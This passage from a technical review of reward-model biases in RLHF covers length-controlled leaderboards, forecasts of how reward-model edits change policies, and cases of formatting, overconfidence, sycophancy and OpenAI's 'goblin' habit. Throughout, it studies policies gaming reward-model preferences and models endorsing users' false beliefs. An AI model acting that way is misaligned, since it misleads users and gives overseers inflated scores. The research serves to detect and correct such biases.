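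Length control weakened the incentive to write more but did not remove it. For five of the six models in the table of prompts, asking for detail still gave the highest length-controlled win rate. Claude 2.1 gained five points from it. The extra detail may have made the answers better, or the regression may have removed only part of the judge's bias. In either case, a developer choosing between prompts would pick the wordier one, and the score deducts nothing for the extra text.

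This kind of selection resembles best-of-n sampling, applied to whole models instead of single answers, and it increasingly involves reward models. In 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which trains a reward model on millions of votes from Arena's users and uses it to rank new models before enough people have voted. The resulting ranking correlated above 0.98 with the one from live votes, and Arena recommends the method for shortlisting candidates. The high correlation doesn't rule out a preference for length, because a reward model that learned the voters' own preference for length would agree with them more closely. Arena's announcement gives no figures on how the scores vary with length.

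### Does the correction take away earned credit?

A length control, like the corrections to reward models described above, can't separate useful text from padding. LMSYS acknowledges this in its analysis, using the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

Suppose that each additional unit of the length feature raises the log-odds of winning by 0.1 through the extra words alone, and by another 0.3 through the useful content that usually comes with them. A regression that includes length but not content will give length a coefficient of 0.4. If two models would tie at equal length but one writes answers one unit longer, that model wins 60% of comparisons. Removing only the length bias would lower its win rate to 57%, but the length-controlled estimate is 50% because the correction also removes the credit for useful content, which accounts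 for three-quarters of the model's advantage in log-odds.

Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, a step through which the choice of model affects the judge's preference. Using regression to remove a mediator's effect gives the right answer only if nothing unmeasured influences both length and preference. Useful content is unmeasured and influences both, so the objection is correct on this point.

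Defenders of length control can reply that it measures something narrower than which model is better overall. A model that puts more useful content into the same number of words keeps its advantage and loses only the credit that varies with length. The improved agreement with Chatbot Arena is also evidence against most of this credit being deserved, since removing deserved credit should have lowered the benchmark's agreement with human judgments. However, that evidence comes from one judge and fairly simple English instructions, and it may not apply to tasks where a good answer has to be long.

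Publishing both the uncontrolled and the length-controlled score is better than choosing one. The uncontrolled score gives a model full credit for everything associated with length, all of which the controlled score excludes. If the regression estimates the effect of length accurately, the score a model deserves should lie between the two. Narrowing that range requires experiments that deliberately vary the length of answers, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

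Measuring quality directly can also help. Arena now has a factuality leaderboard, introduced on the grounds that rewarding style is not wrong in itself and that style that conceals errors is the greater worry. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, the method checks responses for outright errors instead of estimating how much presentation influenced the vote. This would catch a long answer that adds false claims, but not one that adds true but useless claims.

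Length control also does not correct a judge's other faults. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between the preferences of language-model judges and more concrete measures of alignment. According to Arena, such judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those responses.

### Answer lengths of deployed models

Leaderboards also record how long deployed models' answers are, but these records give little evidence of why length changes. The AlpacaEval figures from March 2024 include three versions of GPT-4 that answered the same 805 instructions. Average answer length fell by 17% from the March 2023 version to the June 2023 version, then rose by 80% from the June version to GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023.

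Because the instructions were the same, a different mix of questions can't explain these changes. A stronger preference for length in OpenAI's reward model could explain the rise, but so could different demonstrations, a different base model or a deliberate decision to give fuller answers. The length-controlled win rates of the three versions were 35.3%, 30.2% and 50.0%. The version with the longest answers still scored highest after the correction, so at least some of the additional text may have been useful.

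More recent data come from 140,000 conversations that LMArena, as the site was then called, released with *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The conversations date from April to July 2025, and the dataset includes token counts, so researchers can calculate how much each model wrote. LMArena's analysis reports that the influence of style on votes had stayed fairly stable over time, but it does not give average answer lengths.

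The calculation will have to separate a model's usual answer length from the effects of the prompts and of earlier rounds in a session. The shares of hard prompts and coding prompts had grown substantially, to 37% and 26%, and such prompts may call for longer answers. About 30% of the votes also came from later rounds, in which both models usually saw the previous winner's answer before writing their own. A normally terse model might write more after reading a long answer.

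Even a perfectly matched set of prompts would show only how long the deployed model's answers are. That length depends on pretraining, demonstrations, reward, training algorithm and generation limit, along with any system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation). Two successive releases may differ in all of these. To estimate the reward model's effect on length, outsiders would need the lengths of answers from the policy just before and just after reinforcement learning, and preferably from the kind of comparison run described earlier.

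## Prospective tests: forecasting a reward model's effect before training

A developer who edits a reward model usually has to train a policy against it to find out how the edit changes the answers. Wang and colleagues tested whether the covariance rule could predict these changes before training. They edited reward models in known ways, recorded their forecasts and then did 54 training runs. The forecasts explained most of the changes in formatting and length. However, two of the eight edits pushed many answers to the generation limit, and a forecast of which edits would do harm was accurate only early in training.

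### Pricing a feature by deleting it

The researchers measure how much a reward model values a feature by the average drop in score when they delete the feature from an answer and leave the rest of the text unchanged. They tested headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. Answers from the starting policies had about 16 headers or bold phrases and about as many list markers. About 39% ended with a summary, and 3% had a resource list.

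The effects of different features on the score do not simply add up. Across 18,537 answers, deleting headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum, so each kind of formatting partly made up for the absence of the other.

Editing an answer can't isolate the effect of length on its reward, because shortening the answer also changes its content. If a random sentence is deleted, the change in reward reflects both the number of words removed and what they said.

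### Planting price changes

The researchers then built reward models with known differences in how much they rewarded particular features. All were trained from the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 5,997 pairs in the same order. About half of the pairs were ordinary preference pairs, and most of the rest matched an answer with a copy that lacked one feature.

Only the training labels differed between the models. Each label gave the probability that the first answer in a pair should win. For a control model, called the placebo, this was $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the first answer's score minus the second's under the original reward model. The placebo therefore learned to reward each feature as much as the original model did. To raise the reward for a feature by $\delta$, the researchers used $\sigma(\Delta + \delta)$ for the pairs that differed in that feature.

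Suppose the original reward model scores an answer one point higher with its headers than without them. The placebo's label is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Raising the reward for headers by four points changes the label to $\sigma(5)$, or 99%, and lowering it by four points changes the label to $\sigma(-3)$, or 5%.

Retraining can alter a reward model even when the amount it rewards each feature of a response, such as length, is meant to stay the same. Comparing each run with a placebo run, in which the reward model is retrained with no intended change, accounts for this.

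The planted changes were meant to be four points, or 1.85 standard deviations of the original scores. But on the starting policies' answers, the reward for headers changed by only 0.45 to 0.87 standard deviations, and the reward for list markers by 0.20 to 0.49. The forecasts accounted for this shortfall because they used the retrained models' actual scores.

Each edited reward model gave either a higher or a lower reward for each of four features. The researchers used a balanced half of the 16 possible combinations, which gave eight edited models. They started with six policies, each with 1.7 billion parameters and 600 steps of earlier reinforcement learning. They trained each policy for another 50 steps against the placebo, then made nine copies of it and trained each copy for 200 steps, one against the placebo and eight against the edited models. The nine runs from each policy shared a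 random seed and the order of prompts.

β was 0.005 and the generation limit 1,024 tokens. The training algorithm was RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation of the scores.

### Two ways to forecast the change

Before the runs, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy and scored them with all the reward models. Write $\Delta r$ for the difference between an answer's score under an edited model and its score under the placebo. The covariance forecast for a feature $f$ is

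$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[f] \approx \kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta r).$$

The price forecast uses the change $\Delta p_j$ in the price of one unit of each feature $f_j$:

$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[f] \approx \kappa \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(f, f_j)\,\Delta p_j.$$

All the covariances are within-prompt. The two forecasts agree if the edit only adds a fixed amount of reward for each unit of the listed features. If the edit also changes the reward for something else, only the covariance forecast includes that change.

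The coefficient $\kappa$ is how far the policy moves per unit of covariance. The researchers fitted it to the results, separately for each feature, so they had predicted in advance only the direction of each change and its size relative to the others, not its absolute size. The fitted values for the covariance forecast were between 41 and 49, less than a quarter of the 200 that $1/\beta$ would give.

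Wang and colleagues based their main comparison on six of the eight edits. For 20 of the resulting changes, the forecast direction was the same for all six starting policies, and both methods got all 20 directions right. The covariance forecast predicted the size of the changes better, explaining 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps, compared with 50% for the price forecast.

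This gap came from length, where the price forecast explained 7% of the change and the covariance forecast explained 84%. The price forecast did better for headers (87% compared with 71%) and worse for list markers (66% compared with 91%). The table gives the changes in length relative to the placebo, in standard deviations of length within a prompt, averaged over the six starting policies.

| Header price | List-marker price | Summary price | Observed change in length | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
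|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Lower | +1.28 | +0.62 | −0.47 |
| Lower | Higher | Lower | +1.54 | +1.17 | −0.19 |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | +1.18 | +1.54 | +0.22 |
| Higher | Lower | Higher | +0.54 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| Higher | Higher | Lower | +2.01 | +1.67 | +0.46 |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | +0.81 | +1.03 | +0.40 |

Answers grew longer even when the rewards for all three features fell. The covariance forecast predicted this, while the forecast based on the feature rewards predicted shorter answers. Wang and colleagues explain that an edit can change the reward for longer text as well as for formatting, and length is not one of the listed features.

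Part of that missing entry is the reward for added content. Planting the formatting preferences also changed the reward for adding a random sentence, by as much as 0.45 standard deviations. When the researchers included this change in the forecast based on feature rewards, the share it explained rose from 50% to 73%, compared with 82% for the covariance forecast. Some of the improvement may come from the additional fitted term, but most of the gap between the forecasts seems to come from missing feature rewards. The covariance forecast doesn't require a complete list of them.

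The 84% explained share for length measures error against a forecast of no change. Because answers grew under all six edits, the covariance forecast should also be compared with a forecast of equal growth for every edit. With growth set in hindsight at 1.23 standard deviations, the equal-growth forecast would explain 87% of the average changes in the table, while the covariance forecast explains 91%. The published 84% is lower because it treats the six starting policies separately. The evidence is therefore strong that the covariance forecast can predict when an edit will lengthen answers, but weaker that it can predict which of several edits will lengthen them most.

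The spread of a reward model's scores also affects answer length. Under the three edits with the widest spread, answers ended up 134 tokens longer on average than the placebo's. In a second batch, the researchers rescaled the scores so that every reward model started with the same spread, and the difference fell to 68 tokens. Part of that drop came from the placebo, whose answers were 15 to 22 tokens longer in the second batch than in the first.

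### The two edits left out

Before the runs, the researchers decided to exclude from the main analysis any edit that caused more than 10% of answers to reach the generation limit. This rule excluded two edits, both of which raised the reward for closing summaries and lowered it for headers. By step 200, 48% of answers under one edit and 30% under the other had reached the limit, compared with 2–3% under the placebo.

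Leaving out two of the eight edits did not inflate the covariance forecast's accuracy. With all eight included, it explained 83% of the change in length, while the price forecast explained only 15%. But the generation limit cut answers short under the two omitted edits, so their full length is unknown, and 83% may overstate how well the covariance forecast predicts such extreme growth.

The exclusion limits how useful the main result is to a developer, who cannot apply the 10% rule before training because it depends on the outcome. The 82% covers only edits that did not cause runaway length, and a developer worried about length would most want a warning about the ones that did. The size of the summary edit would not have been enough of a warning, because two other edits raised the reward for summaries by the same intended amount, along with the reward for headers, and stayed in the main analysis.

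### Replacing the reward model

Developers more often replace a reward model with a better one than deliberately build a preference into it. Wang and colleagues tested replacement with three new reward models. Two were built on Qwen, one trained on 20,000 pairs and the other on 80,000, and the third was built on Llama and trained on 20,000. They continued training from three of the starting policies, either with the original reward model or with a replacement.

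This was a stricter test, because the researchers reused the values of $\kappa$ from the planted edits and fitted nothing to the new runs. The covariance forecast explained 66% of the change at step 200 and predicted the direction correctly in all seven cases where the forecasts for the three policies agreed. The worst error came with the Llama model, where the policy added 3.5 times as many headers as predicted. When the researchers refit the coefficients, the covariance forecast explained 77% and the price forecast 30%.

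Answers became longer under all three replacements, as forecast. They also got better, according to the average score of two stronger reward models from Skywork, which the study used as its measure of true quality. The Skywork models may also have length biases, but if their scores are right, a developer who judged the replacements by length alone would have rejected improvements.

The forecast also worked with GRPO. The researchers repeated the six edits from three starting policies, dividing the scores by their standard deviation within each prompt to match GRPO. This version of the forecast got all 22 consistent directions right and explained 75% of the change, compared with 55% for the price forecast.

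### Which edits do harm

The researchers also forecast harm, which they measured as the gap between an answer's score under the original reward model and its score under the Skywork models, both on a standard scale. They call this gap rent. Rent can be used as the feature $f$ in the covariance forecast without guessing which habit the policy will pick up.

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six planted edits by their effect on rent with a rank correlation of 0.94. A random ordering would do that well less than 1% of the time. By steps 160 to 200, the ranking had largely reversed, and the correlation was −0.77. The edit with the lowest forecast rent lowered the price of headers and raised that of list markers. It reduced rent by 0.03 standard deviations in the early period, but by the end it had increased rent by 0.23, more than any other edit.

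A short trial run would not have predicted the final ranking, since the ranking after about 25 steps was also nearly the opposite of the final one. The ranking reversed again when the researchers equalised the spread of scores, and again when they used GRPO. But the three replacement models kept their order throughout, and the forecast had ranked them correctly.

Wang and colleagues think the difference is related to lowering the reward for something the policy already does often. After the two edits in the main analysis that lowered the reward for headers, header use fell by more than twice the forecast amount, and the policy moved further from its starting point than under the other edits. None of the replacements lowered the reward for headers. But in a later test, where the researchers raised and lowered the rewards for formatting by the same amount, quality did not consistently fall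 as the policy moved further. The cause of the reversal is still uncertain.

The same calculation also ranked 13 older changes to the reward, including four length penalties, with a correlation of 0.97 for rent after 100 steps. This is weaker evidence because the researchers already knew those results. The correlation for true quality was only 0.40. Rent can fall because answers improve or because the original reward model scores them lower, so a good forecast of rent may not predict quality well.

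### How β changes the response

To study the effect of β, the researchers raised the reward for headers and list markers and trained for 400 steps at three values of β. The table shows how many more formatting elements there were per answer than with the placebo. The time constant is the number of steps needed for about 63% of the change.

| β | Additional elements after levelling off | Time constant, in steps | Additional elements per step at the start |
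|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

The initial speed hardly depended on β, as the theory predicts, but the final level depended on β less than predicted. Quadrupling β roughly halved the change, whereas it would have cut the change to a quarter if the policies had reached the optimum.

One possible explanation is that something besides the KL penalty, such as clipping, also keeps the policy near its starting point. Adding 0.0065 to every β would account for the results fairly well. In the later test, the best-fitting addition was 0.0029 after the reward for length rose and zero after it fell, so a developer could not simply reuse the correction from one run in another.

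These results are about formatting. The same curves fitted length badly, explaining at most 18% of its variation. In the later test, answers trained with a higher reward for formatting ended 23 tokens longer than the placebo's with β at 0.02 and 100 tokens longer with β at 0.005. With a lower reward for formatting, they ended 3 tokens shorter with β at 0.02 and 150 tokens longer with β at 0.005, though in two of the three runs behind the 150-token figure, more than 10% of answers had reached the length limit. So with the weaker penalty, raising and lowering the reward for formatting both made answers longer, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast based only on the intended change in that reward.

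### Accounting for a change and forecasting it

The covariance in the Price equation uses the actual change in each answer's probability, so the equation can explain a change only after the update. Wang and colleagues instead based their forecast on the difference between two rewards, scaled by the coefficient $\kappa$.

Soubki and colleagues tested the accounting by training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint about the answer. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. To measure how much the model followed wrong hints, they asked it each of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and checked whether its answer changed to match the hint.

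When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model came to follow almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. With four options, as in the sample question, a random hint is right 25% of the time, so hints were useful in training only above that level. The sum of the covariances over 100 updates matched the final change in hint-following to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means following every wrong hint.

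In a second experiment, they tracked 15 patterns of activity inside a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained on school mathematics problems. They trained only the layers after the one where they measured the patterns, so the measurement for a given answer could not change. The changes calculated from the Price equation correlated with the observed changes at 0.98, with a slope of 1.02.

This near-perfect agreement is much less surprising than Wang and colleagues' 82%. The Price equation is exact under the conditions of these experiments, so they tested only whether a limited sample of answers could estimate its terms accurately. The equation would have matched the results just as well if training had made the model follow hints less. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to attribute observed changes, and say that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the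 policy and its traits evolve.

Their second experiment comes closer to a forecast. Patterns that correlated positively with the reward before training generally strengthened, and negatively correlated ones generally weakened. Most of this change happened within three to five updates, while the share of correct answers kept rising, so the initial correlation indicated the direction of the change but not how it would unfold during training.

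Trait Selection Decomposition, the framework for measuring training pressures, also explains changes. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published it in December 2026 and verified it empirically across several kinds of reinforcement learning. They hope to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. For length, it would separate growth caused by the reward model from growth with other causes, such as the way the loss weights long answers. A forecast would still need to estimate how those pressures change as the policy changes.

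### Forecasts in larger training runs

The covariance forecast needs only a few thousand answers and their scores under two reward models, whereas each of the 54 runs took about 14 GPU-hours. It estimates how switching reward models will change a policy's answers compared with keeping the old one, so it does not give the total growth in length over a training run.

All of these tests used small models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the company Reflection trained a 501-billion-parameter model, and suggests two difficulties for forecasts at that scale. One is that raters' criteria for quality can change during training. Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks on answers from the latest versions of the model. At first, raters' overall preferences depended most on whether an answer covered everything relevant, but later they depended more on whether it avoided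 tangents, filler and repetition. A forecast based on the early ratings would have overestimated the quality of fuller answers.

The other difficulty is that starting policies with the same average score can respond differently to the same training. Reflection rewrote the example reasoning used in fine-tuning to make it more concise and less formulaic. The model's initial score in conversation tests did not change, but it then rose much faster under an identical reinforcement learning recipe. During this training, Reflection also penalized final answers in proportion to their length, to offset its reward model's preference for longer ones.

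## Comparison cases: formatting, confidence, sycophancy and verbal habits

Reward models can also overvalue bold text, confident claims, agreement with the user and, in one case, the word "goblin". As with length, training usually moved the policy toward what the reward model favoured. How far it moved depended heavily on how often the policy already showed the behaviour. Some forms of sycophancy became less common even though raters tended to favour agreement.

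### Formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how reward models respond to formatting. For each pattern, such as bold text, they made 200 pairs by taking answers that contained it and removing it without changing the words. A reward model that ignored the pattern would choose the formatted version half the time. FsfairX, which had a large length gap in the audits above, chose it in 95.5% of pairs for bold text and 68.5% for lists, but only 15% for emojis. A version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases chose bold text less often (77.5%) but lists more often (84%).

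To create a preference for formatting, the researchers then removed the formatted answers from a set of preference pairs and added back a few pairs in which a formatted answer won. These made up 0.7% of the data for bold text and 1.4% for lists. The resulting reward model chose bold text in 83% of the test pairs and lists in 80%. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy used each pattern after training against this reward model.

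| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.4% | 27% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 45% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 56% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 47% |

The reward model had similar preferences for bold text and lists, and PPO raised the use of each by about 20 percentage points. Because bold text was very rare before PPO, its odds rose 79-fold, while the odds of a list rose 2.4-fold. At the optimum, the odds of a feature that is either present or absent are multiplied by $e^{w/\beta}$, where $w$ is its reward. With the same β for both patterns, bold text would need about five times the reward of lists to produce these changes.

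That estimate is rough because it assumes that the policy reached the optimum and that all prompts are alike. A large difference is still plausible, since Zhang and colleagues had found that the preference for bold text dominated when they added both formats in equal amounts. The win rates of 83% and 80% could not show such a difference because they measure how often the formatted version scored higher, not by how much.

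The two DPO results show why starting frequency matters. For each prompt, the researchers sampled five answers and trained on the best and the worst. If 0.37% of answers contain bold text, only about 2% of prompts have a bold answer among the five. After its first round, the three-round policy used bold text about as often as the one-round policy did, so about a fifth of prompts would have had a bold answer among the five in the next round. Both versions used the same total number of prompts, but the three-round version also replaced the reference policy after each round. This loosened the KL constraint, so fresh samples may not explain the whole difference.

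A large effect also occurred without planting. Two policies that other groups trained from the same starting model, using ordinary reward models, used bold text in 41.5% and 7.9% of their answers.

A length-controlled evaluation would not have detected any of this. The PPO policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 28.8%, and some of that gain may have come from formatting. In the paired test, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, bold text had a win rate of 89.5%, counting ties as half a win.

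### Stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues added confidence scores to copies of the same answer. Reward models consistently rated copies with scores of 7 to 10 above copies with scores of 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO in two separate runs, using the same reward model and a β of 0.01. One run used ordinary prompts, and the other asked for a confidence score in a quarter of its single-turn prompts.

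They reported each policy's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If a policy is overconfident at every confidence level, adding this error to its accuracy gives its average stated confidence. By that calculation, average confidence across six sets of questions, answered without written reasoning, was about 94% before training, 95% after the ordinary run and 99.7% after the run that asked for scores. On two of the sets, the last policy seems to have stated 100% confidence in every answer, although it was right 10% of the time on one and 50% on the other.

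The reward model preferred high confidence scores equally in both runs, but a policy can learn to exploit that preference only if it writes confidence scores during training. After the ordinary PPO run, the Llama policy's calibration error fell on four of the six test sets as accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as harming calibration. Lamparth and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence rose under a length penalty but stayed near its starting level without one.

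A third run used the same prompts as the second, but with a reward model retrained to prefer high confidence scores on good answers and low ones on bad answers. Average stated confidence was at most 92%, and accuracy was about the same. This comparison is close to ideal for measuring realised exploitation, and it puts the effect of the bias at around eight percentage points. This slightly overstates the effect, because the retrained model, besides lacking the bias, also rewarded doubt about bad answers.

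The experiment also shows little about how strong the preference was, because confidence started at 94% and could not exceed 100%. A much stronger preference would have produced almost the same increase. A limit on generation length hides the strength of a length bias in the same way.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how each feature affected which answer people preferred, holding the others constant. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six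 percentage points.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, raising the probability that a rater prefers an answer from 50% to 56% takes a score difference of 0.24 points. The slight skew toward longer answers in the WebGPT data implied almost the same difference, 0.23 points, and answers there more than doubled in length. By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

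They suggest that the results were mixed because sycophancy is only one of several things the reward model favours. The same data rewarded truthfulness. Suppose, with invented figures, that agreeing with the user adds 0.24 points and saying something false subtracts 0.5. Agreeing with a mistaken user then lowers the score by 0.26 points, so training discourages it. Training still encourages praising a poem that the user likes, because this adds 0.24 points and involves no false statement.

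A fall in sycophancy therefore doesn't prove that the reward model was unbiased. The researchers made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversation it scored. Best-of-n with the ordinary version chose less truthful answers than best-of-n with this one, so the bias had an effect even where total sycophancy did not rise.

Later results are just as uneven. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), best-of-n against the reward model Starling-RM did not increase sycophantic feedback. The paper says this may be because the reward model was trained only on synthetic preferences and because truthfulness competed with sycophancy. Yet Starling-LM, the policy trained against it, was sycophantic. Its feedback was more positive than for neutral requests 70% of the time when the user liked a poem and 7% of the time when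 the user disliked it. Most of that difference probably came from earlier stages of training.

Newer reward models still favour agreement with users. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The study did not examine whether policies learn this preference in training, so these figures measure only the incentive to agree.

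Sycophancy was also harder to remove than length bias. Deleting a direction from the reward model's activations could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without causing side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

Even the change in the policy's sycophancy is hard to measure. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 models from before and after post-training and argues that this count conflates how far the objection moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose an objection lowers the log-odds of the original answer by 1. A model that gave this answer a probability of 55% falls to 31% and switches, while a model that started at 95% falls to 87% and keeps its answer. According to the paper, post-training changes firmness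 far more than the effect of the objection, so some reported changes in sycophancy may be changes in firmness.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how a reward for a playful style gave the company's models an odd verbal habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The Nerdy personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

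OpenAI compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This is a within-prompt comparison, the kind that matters for training. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference in reward or how often the words appeared before training.

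The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that prompt. The same network writes all the answers, so a habit learned in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which outputs from reinforcement learning became examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Such a loop could also make a KL penalty ineffective, because the penalty doesn't discourage a habit that the reference policy already has.

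OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered that personality. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the mentions.

The concentration in one personality and the within-task comparison are strong evidence that the reward was a cause. OpenAI did not report a matching run without the reward, so how much of the increase the reward caused is unknown. No benchmark had detected the habit. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check.

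### A planted preference that barely reached the policy

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a preference to help outsiders detect whether a company trains on its users' documents. They put a marker in some documents and biased the feedback toward answers that responded to the marker with a distinctive string, such as random capital letters. These examples made up 1% of the training data. The researchers trained reward models on the feedback, then used PPO or GRPO to train policies with about 2 billion parameters.

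The marker raised the reward for an answer containing the string by 0.48 points in question answering and 0.53 in meeting summaries. After training, it increased the log-probability of the string by only 0.08 and 0.12 nats, respectively. The paper treats the ratio of the log-probability increase to the reward increase, 17% and 23% for the two tasks, as the share of the reward model's preference that reached the policy.

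The behaviour changed very little. An increase of 0.08 nats makes the string 8% more likely, and 0.12 nats makes it 13% more likely, so a string that was rare before training would still be rare. But the 17% and 23% figures have no fixed meaning, because they are ratios of nats to reward points. Doubling both every score and β would leave the optimal policy unchanged but halve the ratio.

A better comparison is with the change expected at the optimum. If the marker affects no other scores and the string starts out extremely rare, an extra 0.48 points should raise the string's log-probability by 0.48/β. That is 12 nats with the GRPO setting of β = 0.04 and 48 nats with the PPO setting of β = 0.01. The observed change was less than 1% of either figure.

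Chen, Yuan and Kairouz say the weak transmission is consistent with KL-penalised training, but with β this low, the penalty alone would have allowed a far larger change. A lack of examples is a more likely cause. The researchers note that a policy can't discover the reward for a string it almost never writes, so they added an instruction to the prompt to insert it. Even then, the effect almost vanished when they cut the planted examples from 1% of the data to 0.1%.

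### Position, a bias the policy cannot use

Language models that compare two answers side by side often favour the one they see first. The policy doesn't choose the order, so it can't gain this advantage by writing differently. If the order is random, position is also uncorrelated with every feature of the answer. The bias adds noise to the comparison but doesn't push training toward any particular kind of answer. A reward model that scores each answer separately doesn't have this bias.

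Fein and colleagues found that the accuracy of reward models on multiple-choice questions depended on where the correct option appeared, with deviations of 2% to 28%. A policy could exploit this by choosing the letter the reward model favours.

### The cases beside length

For length, the table uses the WebGPT run from Singhal and colleagues. For formatting, it uses the PPO run with the planted preference. For confidence, it uses the Llama run whose prompts included a request for scores.

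| Feature | Variation in the starting policy | What it earned | What opposed it | Would evaluation notice? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Average of 100 tokens; spread not reported | Correlation of 0.72 with the score | β of 0.04; limit of 156 tokens in training | Yes, if someone counts tokens | Rose to 230 tokens |
| Bold text | In 0.4% of answers | Won 83% of paired tests; size not reported | β of 0.01 | Not with length control alone | Rose to 22.7% of answers |
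| Lists | In 27% of answers | Won 80% of paired tests; size not reported | β of 0.01 | Not with length control alone | Rose to 47% of answers |
| Stated confidence | Average of about 94%; spread within prompts not measured | High scores preferred; size not reported | β of 0.01; top of the scale | Only in calibration tests | Rose to about 99.7% |
| Sycophancy | Spread within prompts not measured | Up to six points in human choices | Reward for truthfulness; β not reported | Only if test users state views | Some forms rose, others fell |
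| "Goblin" | Not reported | Favoured in 76.2% of datasets; size not reported | Not reported | No; users and staff noticed | Up 175% after GPT-5.1 |
| Planted string | Not reported | 0.48 to 0.53 points | β of 0.01 or 0.04 | Only by comparing log-probabilities | 8–13% more likely |

The second column has the most serious gaps. The covariance rule requires the variation among answers to the same prompt, and none of these studies reports it. The frequencies for bold text and lists are only a partial substitute, because whether an answer contains a list depends partly on the prompt.

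### Where length is a poor guide

A policy can add a sentence to almost any answer, so a batch of samples nearly always contains both longer and shorter answers for training to select from. Training could act on headers and list markers nearly as easily in Wang and colleagues' forecasting tests, because the average answer contained many of both. Sycophancy requires a suitable prompt, so *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures it on prompts that signal a false belief. If few users in a training set state an opinion, even a strong preference for agreement has few chances to affect training.

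Corrections designed for length can also fail on rarer features. Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN, which relies on correlations across a batch, to bold text. Fewer than 2% of the answers in their data contained bold text, so the correlation was unstable because many batches had none. The correction reduced the reward model's preference for bold text from 89% to 56%, but its accuracy on ordinary chat pairs fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. When the researchers grouped the pairs that contained bold text and skipped the correction for batches without any, the preference fell to 54.5% and accuracy was 98.0%. Lists, which were about 20 times as common, did not need this change at the same setting.

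Length is also easy to track, because a developer can count tokens in every run without suspecting a problem. Counting a verbal habit, such as overuse of the word "goblin", requires the developer to think of that word first. Broader checks, such as comparing the frequency of every word before and after training, could help, but they would still miss habits that don't depend on particular words.

The greatest difference is that a rare behaviour may never appear in training. In a run that samples 60,000 answers, a behaviour with a frequency of one in a million has about a 6% chance of appearing even once. Two runs with the same reward model and starting policy could therefore end quite differently, depending on whether the behaviour appears early enough to spread. A developer who suspects a particular habit can write examples by hand and score them with the reward model, which would show whether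 it rewards the habit before the policy starts producing it.
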